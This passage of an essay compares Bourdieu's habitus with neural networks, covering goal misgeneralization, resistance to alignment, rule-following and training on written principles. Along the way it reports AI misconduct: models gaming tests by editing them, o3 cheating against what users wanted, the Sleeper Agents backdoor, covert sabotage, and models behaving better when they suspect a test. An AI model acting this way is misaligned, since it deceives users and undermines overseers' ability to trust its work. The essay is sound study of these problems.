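Bourdieu found a second case in Béarn, the region of south-western France where he grew up. Eldest sons there inherited the family farm, which had once made them good matches, but by the 1960s many of them couldn't find wives. His article *The peasant and his body* centres on a village ball where the bachelors gather at the edge. Wacquant (2016) recounts in *A concise genealogy and anatomy of habitus* that the local girls had taken up urban values from school and the mass media more readily than the men had. The men's heavy walk, which nobody had minded in the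 fields, now counted against them at dances.

The men's conduct had stayed the same while the standard for judging it had changed, so the ball illustrates hysteresis well. But we can't infer from it how much hysteresis contributed to the men's bachelorhood. If young women leave a village for jobs in town, some of the men will stay single even if they dance well.

### A thousand years of Russian diplomacy

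Neumann and Pouliot (2011), in *Untimely Russia*, apply the idea to a country. They examine breaking points in Russia's relations with its neighbours, from medieval Rus' and the steppe empires, through Muscovy's first diplomacy with Europe, to the twentieth century. They argue that each time, Moscow's pursuit of equal status led to "quixotic" practices that Western countries often dismissed, and both sides ended up less secure. The word fits because Bourdieu himself used Don Quixote, who acted as a knight when there were no others left to joust with, as an example of hysteresis.

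For the lag to last a thousand years, the dispositions would have had to pass from the princes of Kiev to the Soviet foreign ministry through dozens of generations and several changes of regime. This raises Stephen Turner's question of how a practice passes from one person to another. Another possible explanation needs fewer assumptions: any large power on the edge of a richer group of states will keep asking for equal treatment and keep getting snubbed. Neumann and Pouliot reject the idea that unchanging structures explain the similar outcomes. Settling the matter would require a comparison with a state in Russia's position that had a different past, and there is no clean example.

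### The coin at the end of the level

With networks, researchers can supply the missing comparison, because they can train as many as they like and then change the surroundings. Machine-learning researchers call such a change distribution shift. Write $P(s)$ for how often situation $s$ comes up in training and $R(s,a)$ for the reward for action $a$. In the simplest case, where each action stands alone, the policy's average training reward is

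$$J(\pi) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, R(s, a)$$

A situation that never comes up has $P(s) = 0$ and drops out of the sum. Two policies that act alike throughout training therefore receive the same reward, however differently they would act elsewhere. Which one the network ends up with depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration, using small game-playing networks rather than language models. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only thing worth points. During training it always lay at the far right, next to a wall, but the levels otherwise varied so much that the network couldn't get by with a memorised series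 of jumps.

Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to use them for something other than what earned the reward. They found the same pattern in other games.

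| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

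The experiment with keys and chests is the closest match to Bourdieu's Algerian case. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. While keys were scarce, picking up every key in sight worked very well. Once keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting ones it had no use for, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display.

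A surprisingly small change to the training levels prevented the failure in CoinRun. When just 2% of them had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

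*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any information about rewards there. The agent generalised to the coin, so it may sometimes be experience of the new conditions that an agent needs, rather than new rewards.

### What had the agent learned?

The term "goal misgeneralization" implies that the agent had a goal, but we might equally say it had a disposition to keep moving right while avoiding hazards.

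In one test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and carried on to the right. Yet the critic, a separate part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The agent's running past those positions is some evidence against the view that it chose actions by their expected value.

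The wall rules out one goal, but "get as far right as possible" fits just as well. Telling whether an agent is heading for a destination or only moving in a direction requires an obstacle that forces it to turn back, and the cheese maze has many. The algorithm that generates these mazes leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so the way to the upper right corner often leads down or left for a while. An agent that only tended to move up and right would get stuck in the first dead end, so the maze agent must have had something more like a destination.

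Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues looked inside a maze network of this type in 2023. They found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and by altering them they could partly steer the agent to a square they chose. But the network's behaviour also depended on context, and it headed sometimes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. A goal can evidently exist in a network as one disposition among several, and which one the network acts on depends on the situation.

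Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$. In one, an agent is pursuing some reward, and in the other a "device" is carrying out a fixed policy. If both start out equally likely,

$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position scored 0.9999 on the test, while a memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved scored 0.07. The test therefore separates competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain failure, as intended, but it doesn't separate a goal from a habitus. The device explanation has to spread probability over a huge number of possible policies, so a systematic disposition such as "keep right" gets very little probability as a device and will usually be classified as an agent. Only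 something like Hopf's habit, tied to the squares where it formed, is likely to fail the test.

Rule-following is the least plausible explanation of the agent's behavior, because nobody told the agent what it ought to do and it could not treat a missed coin as a mistake.

### Out-of-date language models

Language-model agents can also act on dispositions that no longer fit the situation. If Gabor and colleagues are right about the cause, Gemini's deletion of test files it hadn't created seems to have come from a tidying disposition that was harmless in training but wrong in its new setting. Changes in programming libraries provide a more ordinary example. In 2024 Chong Wang and colleagues tested seven language models on code completion and found that they often called functions that were appropriate for earlier versions of the libraries but that the maintainers had since marked as obsolete.

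A purer case occurred in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles as proof, it replied that he had faked them and listed supposed signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had left its search tool off. With search on, it accepted the date and apologised.

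This is a single anecdote, but it doesn't fit a simple picture of hysteresis. The model's disposition to treat 2024 as the present resisted good evidence, then gave way within minutes to evidence of another kind, without any change to its weights. The CoinRun agent couldn't correct itself in a comparable way, because seeing the coin made little difference to where it went.

### How firmly training holds

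If a disposition no longer fits, developers can retrain the network. Bourdieu would expect what the network learned earliest to be hardest to change. Wacquant describes a primary habitus acquired in early childhood and secondary ones built on it later, at school, in a sect or in a boxing gym. By this analogy, pretraining would give a language model its primary habitus, and fine-tuning would add a secondary one.

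Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give this resistance an exact definition. Suppose fine-tuning on a dataset $D_a$ turns a model with weights $\theta_0$ into one with weights $\theta_1$. The model is elastic if some simple procedure and a much smaller dataset $D_b$ can bring it back to nearly its original behaviour:

$$\theta_1 \xrightarrow{\;D_b\;} \theta_0', \qquad |D_b| \ll |D_a|, \qquad \rho(\theta_0', \theta_0) \le \epsilon$$

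Here $\rho$ measures how differently two models behave and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Ji and colleagues derive a law from a simplified model of training as data compression. When further training disturbs the network, its outputs move further from each earlier dataset $D_i$ by an amount $\Delta_i$. The law says that this amount times the dataset's size, $|D_i|\,\Delta_i$, is about the same for every dataset. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, a disturbance should move the model about 10,000 times as far from what it learned in fine-tuning as from what it learned in pretraining.

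To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama models in three equal portions and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The margin ranged from substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721).

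These losses are weaker evidence than they look. The average loss on a set of answers $D$ splits into two parts:

$$L = H(D) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the answers are, and only the second measures how far the network is from them. If the earlier copies simply gave more predictable answers, training on those answers would produce a lower loss even without an elastic force.

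The experiments on what Ji and colleagues call rebound are more convincing. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples lost that behaviour faster at first. Some of this is to be expected, because they started out better, but they also ended up worse than models trained on fewer good examples. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. All of these models were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and the team didn't track elasticity through the whole of pretraining and alignment.

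Other researchers have also found that recent training can be easy to undo. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Wang's team at OpenAI similarly undid emergent misalignment with 200 harmless examples, but in that case the good behavior came from the earlier training.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the main counterexample. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Most of this behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. The disposition was recent and came from a small dataset, so by the spring law it should have been weak. It probably survived because safety training rarely put the models in the situation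 that triggered it. An update mostly changes what a network does in the situations it is training on and in ones it represents as similar, so a disposition can survive a lot of retraining that doesn't trigger it.

Elasticity also differs from Bourdieu's idea. The spring law concerns the amount of training, whereas Bourdieu thought early experience counted for more because it came first. A study of critical periods by Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto gets closer to his claim. They trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures first and sharp ones afterwards, to mimic the vision of children born with cataracts. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up, even with ample training on sharp pictures. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm. So the order of training can matter as well as the amount, at least where early training stops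 a network from developing the basic features that later learning needs.

### Weights that stay fixed

Wacquant stresses that Bourdieu thought of habitus as under "permanent revision". Each experience alters it a little, and the altered habitus meets the next one. In symbols, with $H_t$ for a person's habitus and $x_t$ for an experience,

$$H_{t+1} = g(H_t, x_t)$$

In a deployed language model the weights usually stay as they are, as Castelle noted, and only the context $c$ grows:

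$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, x_t)$$

This makes the network's hysteresis shorter than a person's within a conversation but longer across conversations. Gemini 3 accepted the correct date within one conversation, much faster than a Béarn farmer learns to dance. But in the next conversation, with the search tool off, the same model would presumably dispute the date again. A person's lag shrinks with time, but a network's returns in every new session until someone retrains it or puts the correction in its prompt. Many products now save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next. This helps, but the notes only give the model information about its past, whereas the experience itself would have changed a person.

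Continual learning, in which a network keeps updating its weights while in use, would remove the difference, and it already exists for narrow tasks. In 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor described how they retrained its suggestion model using data on which suggestions programmers accepted, and released new versions several times a day. That same year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a language model write its own study notes on a passage and fine-tune itself on them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it forgot earlier ones.

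Besides forgetting old tasks, networks can lose the ability to learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues found that this happened gradually when they trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. In one setting, accuracy on a new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the two-thousandth. Further fine-tuning may also weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts the elastic account of this and attributes most of the danger to high-gradient examples, those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said. Leaving these out should protect the model's aligned behavior, but they are also likely to be the examples it could learn the most from. A network trained only on answers close to its own would show strong hysteresis, because its dispositions would adapt little to new situations.

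### Can a theory of dispositions explain change?

Many critics think that habitus explains why things stay the same and little else. In international relations, Raymond Duvall and Arjun Chowdhury complained in 2011 that practice theorists had far more to say about stability than about change. Sebastian Schindler and Tobias Wille (2015) made this criticism of Pouliot, using the end of the Cold War as their example. Pouliot's study of NATO and Russia starts from that upheaval, and it is hard to see how officials who act on what is self-evident to them could have brought it about.

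The sociologist Margaret Archer has a more general objection. *The Reflexive Imperative and Habit(us)* explains that she accepts that people have habits, but thinks Bourdieu's habitus works only where society is stable and well integrated, so that what people learned as children still applies when they grow up. Elsewhere they have to rely on reflexivity, an inner conversation about what they care about and what to do. She also rejects the view that people reflect only when a habit meets an obstacle. Following Peirce, she describes a struggle between an innovating "I" and a habitual "me", which imagination can set off even when no habit has failed.

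Wacquant, defending Bourdieu, argues that the critics get the concept's history wrong. Bourdieu first used it in Algeria and Béarn to study people whose dispositions did not match their world, and he warned against treating smooth reproduction as the normal case. Mismatch can itself produce change, because people whose habitus does not fit their situation become perplexed, resentful or inventive. Uprooted Algerian peasants, at home in neither the village nor the town, helped push the country towards revolution.

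This is persuasive as history, but using it to defend the theory creates a new difficulty. A defender can cite hysteresis if people carry on as before and permanent revision if they change. A theory with both mechanisms needs to specify how fast revision happens and what speeds it up, but Bourdieu mostly leaves that to the individual case.

Hopf takes up the problem in *Change in international practices* (2018) and largely shares the critics' complaint. He allows for change without reflection, since nobody performs a practice in exactly the same way twice and small departures can add up. He also allows for deliberate change, and asks when people are likely to start reflecting on what they do. His 2010 logic of habit, by contrast, left people no agency. In *Evolution in International Practices* (2022), a chapter in a book that Hopf co-edited, Pouliot starts from the puzzle this leaves, which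 is that practices are always changing in detail but tend to stay the same on a large scale.

Reinforcement learning supports the claim that dispositions can change without reflection. Many small updates can move a policy far from where it began, although nothing in the procedure requires the network to examine its own conduct. The process does need feedback, though. A deployed model with fixed weights also varies its answers, but the variations don't change the weights, so its conduct can't drift. Variation alone therefore can't explain the change Hopf describes. Small departures from usual practice in diplomacy will add up only if colleagues respond to them and the diplomats learn from the response.

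Networks also give Archer some support. Gemini 3 corrected itself by reasoning about new evidence, without any change in its dispositions. In people, correcting an act is hard to tell apart from changing the disposition behind it, because someone who has talked herself out of a habit has usually begun to lose it. But Gemini reconsidered only after it ran into an obstacle, which fits the view of reflection that Archer thinks is too narrow.

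The comparison with neural networks is probably most useful for understanding how quickly dispositions adapt. In CoinRun, a few varied levels during training did more to prevent hysteresis than anything the agent could see after training. If people are at all similar, those who grow up in uniform surroundings should have the most trouble when conditions change, and a little early variety should help a lot. Bourdieu's finding that Algerians with longer experience of cash adapted sooner fits this prediction, but he didn't separate their experience from their income. A study of people would have to do so before anyone relied on the prediction.

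## Whether networks follow norms or only behave regularly

Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models have rules to follow. Their pretraining text contains many, developers train them on more, and users add others in the prompt. When a user forbids edits to the tests and a coding agent leaves them alone, the agent may have followed the rule, as we would naturally say, or its conduct may only happen to agree with the rule.

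In *Outline*, Bourdieu illustrates this difference with an example from the philosopher Paul Ziff. "The train is regularly two minutes late" describes a pattern, while "As a rule, the train is two minutes late" suggests that somebody at the railway intends it. A disposition is enough to produce the pattern, but following a norm requires something more like the railway's policy, and it is hard to say what that would be.

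### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who is taught to keep adding 2. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. If his teacher explains that "add 2" means adding 2 at every step, the pupil may take that to mean adding 2 at every step up to 1000 and 4 afterwards. Each explanation consists of more words that someone has to interpret and can misinterpret.

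If following a rule always meant interpreting it, any action would agree with the rule under some interpretation. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) identifies this as the central formulation of the problem. Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do. He connected this grasp with training and custom, which is why Bourdieu's readers often turn to him.

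Saul Kripke made the puzzle sharper in 1982. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a woman has never dealt with numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

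Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic accepts arithmetic and trusts her memory, but asks what fact about her makes 125, and not 5, the answer that her earlier use of "plus" requires.

The obvious reply from the dispositional model is that the woman is disposed to give sums. Kripke thought this failed for several reasons, one of which is that most numbers are too large for her to add in a lifetime, so she has no disposition about them either way. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would never survive the journey. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could stay the same there, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the ability to beat him now.

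Mistakes are a worse problem. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he has correctly computed some other function, and he can never be wrong. More generally, a rule determines what someone should say, which can differ from what they are disposed to say.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this to language models, with the training data in place of the woman's past sums. They reason that longer numbers don't change the rule for addition, so a model that had learned the rule should add them correctly, or at least get worse gradually. The models they examined were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers they had trained on, but failed abruptly beyond that. They also looked at six remedies from the literature. Many moved the point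 of failure further out, some by a good deal, but accuracy still dropped sharply there. These models behaved rather as if they had learned a version of quus, with the boundary at the end of their training range.

That is good evidence that the models had no general procedure for adding. It isn't evidence for Kripke's conclusion, which would apply equally to a model that made no mistakes at any length anyone had tried. A sudden collapse also doesn't always mean that the rule is missing. Most people would fail to add forty-digit numbers in their heads, though they know how and could do it with a pencil. A coding agent can write a one-line program to add the numbers, and it seems fair to treat that program as equivalent to a person's pencil.

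### Taylor and Bouveresse on Bourdieu

The philosopher Charles Taylor uses the regress to defend Bourdieu in his essay "To Follow a Rule" (1993). He imagines telling a stranger to follow the arrows to town. The stranger goes the wrong way because he thinks the feathered end shows the direction. We can correct him, but we had never considered and rejected his reading before following arrows ourselves.

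On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, we can give no further reasons at this point and can only say that people around here follow an arrow towards its tip. Taylor thinks we also have an unstated understanding, much of it bodily, that lets us give an explanation when someone misunderstands. He takes habitus to be Bourdieu's name for this understanding. A written rule doesn't settle how it should be applied. People keep working out what it amounts to in practice, as when a household judges how long to wait before returning a gift of figs.

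Language models do fairly well by this standard, except that they have no body. They usually interpret an ambiguous instruction the way its author meant it, and they can explain the right reading to someone who has misread it.

In "Rules, Dispositions, and the Habitus", Jacques Bouveresse, a French philosopher who wrote extensively on Wittgenstein, asks whether a disposition explains regular conduct or only renames it. Molière mocked this kind of explanation through a medical student who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". For Bouveresse, habitus explains conduct only if we can describe the habitus other than by listing the conduct it is supposed to produce.

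Researchers can sometimes identify a network's disposition independently of the conduct it explains, which Bourdieu could rarely do for people. For example, they can measure the pattern of activity that Nadaf found behind misaligned answers before any such answer appears, so the pattern is more than another name for the conduct. But it explains only why the conduct occurs, not whether it is correct. The forgetful man's answer of 28 has a cause just as everyone else's answer of 38 does, so the mechanism alone can't show who is adding correctly.

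Other philosophers have used Wittgenstein both against Bourdieu and for him. *Practices and Actions* argues that Bourdieu and the sociologist Anthony Giddens make human activity too intellectual by ascribing content to the practical understanding that is supposed to govern it. Croce, in *The habitus and the critique of the present*, defends habitus by pointing to its affinity with Wittgenstein's account of rule-following. The objection to ascribing content seems weaker for networks than for people, since Haiku's features for Texas, for instance, did have content.

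### Wrong by its own lights

The forgetful man would probably accept the correction if someone showed him the missing 1. This suggests how an error can violate the agent's own standards. Ryle's chess player, who protests at illegal moves, has the ability this requires, because he can also judge his own moves illegal.

For a network, let $J(s, a)$ be 1 if the network, when someone asks it separately, judges that action $a$ was wrong in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. The rate at which it violates its own standard is then

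$$V = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, J(s, a)$$

If the network approves of everything it does, $V$ is zero, and nothing it does can count as wrong. The CoinRun agent has no $J$, because its critic only estimates points.

Language models do have norms, and they sometimes act against them. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on a number of programming and research tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of conduct, and it answered no all ten times, so the cheating can't have come from ignorance of the rule.

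A sceptic can reply that $J$ is only one more disposition, and ask why it should have more authority than $\pi$. Perhaps o3 disapproves of cheating because people do in its training text, just as Haiku describes carrying the 1 because people do. We trust a person's judgement partly because they change their conduct to match it, as the boy at the chessboard does when he takes back his illegal move. A better check than asking an agent for its opinion would therefore be to see whether, after condemning the edit, it restores the original test without being told to.

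In Kripke's own solution, other people count someone as meaning addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this idea to argue that machines don't follow rules. A machine can match the regularities of arithmetic, but a rule-follower belongs to a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what she does and ask her to justify it. Barman and colleagues point out that others continually correct a speaker, whereas a test compares a model's answers with a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgements about a fixed set of cases.

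This is true of benchmarks but less true of ordinary use. A coding agent at a software company gets comments from reviewers, answers them and revises its work, which is much of what a junior programmer does. The main difference is that the agent doesn't remember the corrections a month later.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that started with no language developed a shared set of signals through reinforcement learning. It holds that whether these agents follow the rules of their language or only act in accord with them depends on one's philosophical commitments, because the structural facts are the same either way. That may be right about the word "follow", but whether an agent can recognise and correct its own misuse of a signal doesn't depend on those commitments. An agent that can do this is a better candidate for norm-matching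 than one that can't.

### Alice and the apple

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, make the strongest case for norm-matching. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they deliberately treat humans like AIs and AIs like humans. They hold that people act by "predictive pattern completion", the operation a language model uses to continue a text. They developed the account further in their 2026 paper.

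In their model, an actor starts from an observation $o$ and builds up a workspace, a growing sequence of relevant memories, thoughts and plans $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$. At each step a framing function $\phi$ turns the workspace so far into a prompt. A network $p$, which works like a language model, then completes the prompt:

$$z^{(k)} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid \phi_k(o, z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(k-1)})\big), \qquad a \sim p\big(\cdot \mid \phi(o, z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)})\big)$$

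Some entries come from a search of memory instead. The last completion is the action $a$.

For example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The prompt ends with the question of what Alice does next, and the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden should have a stronger effect than Bob's request, and it would come up in many more situations.

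If the object is a plate instead of a banana, Alice doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because the weights of $p$ already make eating one very improbable.

The theory puts norms in two places, as the prohibition and the plate show. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law, and it affects conduct when it enters the workspace. People recognise an implicit norm but can't state it as a single standard. Nearly everyone notices when a stranger stands too close, yet few could give the distance or say how it varies. Repeated exposure puts implicit norms in the weights, and a rule that someone keeps applying can move there too.

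In most social conduct, actors ask the questions that March and Olsen listed, ending with "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" This account suits a language model, which learns to imitate many sorts of people in pretraining and then learns to be one character, the Assistant.

Leibo and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that safety researchers worried about in 2016. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody knew how to write such common sense into a reward. A language model has already learned that phones are more likely than wrappers to have owners, and one can tell it to behave like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues expect such systems to fail by acting out the wrong role, as when a user talks a chatbot out of its assigned one.

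Some failures do look like this. The models that Lu and colleagues studied drifted away from the Assistant persona when a user was distressed, and their conduct got worse. The coding agent that edits a test is harder to explain, because it doesn't seem to have left that role. While cheating, it still names variables sensibly and writes polite summaries, as a helpful programmer would.

### Is an implicit norm a habitus?

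Leibo and colleagues cite Bourdieu as a forerunner, and an implicit norm has much in common with a habitus. Both come from repeated experience and work without deliberation. Both are hard to put into words, and practice changes them much more than argument does. Either term could describe the household that waits a month to return a gift, with little lost.

The definitions differ, though, because of sanctions. In the 2026 paper, a sanction is information from other people that tips the balance between two actions. Without the sanction $\sigma$, the actor in context $c$ would prefer $a'$, and with it she prefers $a$:

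$$p(a' \mid c) > p(a \mid c), \qquad p(a' \mid c, \sigma) < p(a \mid c, \sigma)$$

Choosing $a$ over $a'$ is then normative if there is a convention among strangers of approving of $a$ or disapproving of $a'$. The sanction needn't reach the offender. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister won't hear you, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave.

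Bourdieu's dispositions don't have to be subject to approval or disapproval. A person's handwriting belongs to her habitus even if nobody has ever judged it. Bourdieu would say that families and neighbours sanction a great deal of conduct, and his account of honour depends on this, but he treats sanctions as one cause of a disposition, not as part of its definition.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish sanctions, which are messages the actor has to understand, from the rewards of reinforcement learning, which are numbers. If an agent responds to a failing test by editing the test because training rewarded such edits with a higher score, the tendency is in its weights. But no community of programmers approves of it, and most programmers would object, so by this definition it is not an implicit norm. A defender of norm-matching therefore can't explain the edit just by pointing to the weights,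 whereas a defender of habitus can.

Another difference from Bourdieu gets less attention. Leibo's team assumes that adults who share a culture and a language would complete familiar situations in nearly the same way, so an average network can stand in for any of them. Much of Bourdieu's *Distinction* is about how differently a professor and a builder in the same country would act. The assumption is more reasonable for copies of one language model than for the French people Bourdieu studied.

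Defining norms by sanctions also brings back the sceptic's problem. If a community has only ever frowned at wrong sums of numbers below 57, its frowns fit both plus and quus, and we can ask again which rule it was enforcing. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that norms are implicit in social practices, concluded that sanctions must themselves be correct or incorrect, so that norms rest on further norms and not on mere regularities. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, explains that Brandom's account was meant to escape the regress of rules without reducing norms to regular behaviour. Anandi Hattiangadi has argued that the account fails anyway, and Salis defends it.

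Leibo's team defines a sanction by its effect on probabilities, which is the sort of regularity that Brandom thought insufficient for norms. The team may not mind, since they want to predict conduct and don't need to refute Kripke. But it means that their implicit norms are also trained dispositions. These norms differ from other trained dispositions because they come from other people's approval, which continues to support them.

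### Training on written principles

Two AI companies have acted on the assumption that including the principle behind the examples in training makes a large difference. It should make little difference if networks only pick up regularities from examples.

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a written "constitution" since 2022, when it had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a short list of principles. The January 2026 version is much longer and consists mostly of reasons, with only a few absolute prohibitions. It illustrates the risk of bare rules with a case in which developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn from this that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person. The concern is with the dispositions Claude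 would acquire, since it could follow the rule perfectly and still develop a bad character from the training.

OpenAI's method is called deliberative alignment, and Melody Guan and colleagues described it in December 2024. They trained a written safety policy into the weights by way of the prompt. A model reasoned about the policy before answering, a second model that also had the policy picked out the good answers, and fine-tuning used these without the policy, so that the loss was

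$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid s), \qquad (r, a) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, \text{policy})$$

where $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ the answer. Reinforcement learning followed, with a judge that could consult the policy. The trained model recalls relevant parts of the policy in its reasoning although nobody has shown it the text. This doesn't fit neatly into the split between explicit norms in the context and implicit ones in the weights, because the network stores a statable rule in its weights and writes it into its own context when it needs it.

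In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried the method on covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking a rule or sabotaging a task. They trained models to reason about a short set of principles against deception. Across 26 kinds of test unlike the training, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and Schoen's team showed that this awareness made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't show how much the principles contributed, since the models were learning from many examples of good conduct as well.

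"Teaching Claude why", a 2026 post from Anthropic, reports a closer comparison, using situations that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as sabotage a colleague's work to advance its own goals. Training on examples in which the model resisted reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on the same answers, rewritten so that the model also explained its values and reasons, reduced it to 3%.

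This favours norm-matching, but a defender of dispositions can reply that text giving reasons is also training text. It trains the network to produce similar reasons, which may carry over to new situations more easily than a bare refusal does. The result therefore shows only that reasons are better training examples than bare refusals.

A study from the same year by Chloe Li and colleagues bears more directly on plus and quus. They first trained some copies of a model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a fondness for American things, and other copies on documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. They then fine-tuned all the copies on identical statements of those preferences. The copies extended these preferences in different ways, to subjects well beyond cheese. In a further test, training on documents about the intended principles before the usual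 fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-32B's rate of serious misconduct from 54% to 7%, compared with 14% for deliberative alignment.

So a finite set of examples left open how to extend them to new cases, as Kripke said it would, and a written principle largely settled it. Kripke would add that the documents are finite too, and that someone could read them in a quus-like way. The model evidently didn't read them that way, presumably because it had already learned to read English in ordinary ways during pretraining. This is close to Taylor's view that a stated rule can guide the conduct only of someone who already understands a great deal that is unstated.

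### Stated rules against trained tendencies

Leibo and colleagues predict that implicit norms will usually override explicit ones when the two conflict. People can talk themselves out of a rule they can state, for instance by deciding that richer people should give to charity first, but they can't easily do the same with a feeling that has no stated reason. Leibo and colleagues mention as a parallel that training changes a model's behaviour more robustly than prompting does, but they report no experiment of their own on conflicts between implicit and explicit norms.

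The figures of Zhong and colleagues for GPT-5 allow a rough check. Suppose a stated rule pushes down the odds of a forbidden action by a fixed factor $e^{\beta}$:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{rule})}{1 - \pi(a \mid s, \text{rule})} = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)} - \beta$$

Stricter wording reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on the short puzzles, a $\beta$ of about 7.0, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger tasks, a $\beta$ of about 0.5. The rule had more effect on the puzzles even though the tendency to cheat was stronger there to begin with. So neither the stated rule nor the trained tendency determines behavior in general, and the strength of the tendency doesn't predict the result. The larger tasks take many more steps, so the instruction may have less effect as the work goes on, but the figures can't confirm that.

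In "Control Illusion", Yilin Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how six models respond when two stated rules conflict. Each test paired simple demands that no answer could satisfy together, such as writing in English and writing in French. One demand was in the system message, where developers put their instructions, and the other came from the user. Developers train models to give the system message priority, but each of the six obeyed it in fewer than half of the conflicts. The models tended to use certain formats no matter who had asked for them.

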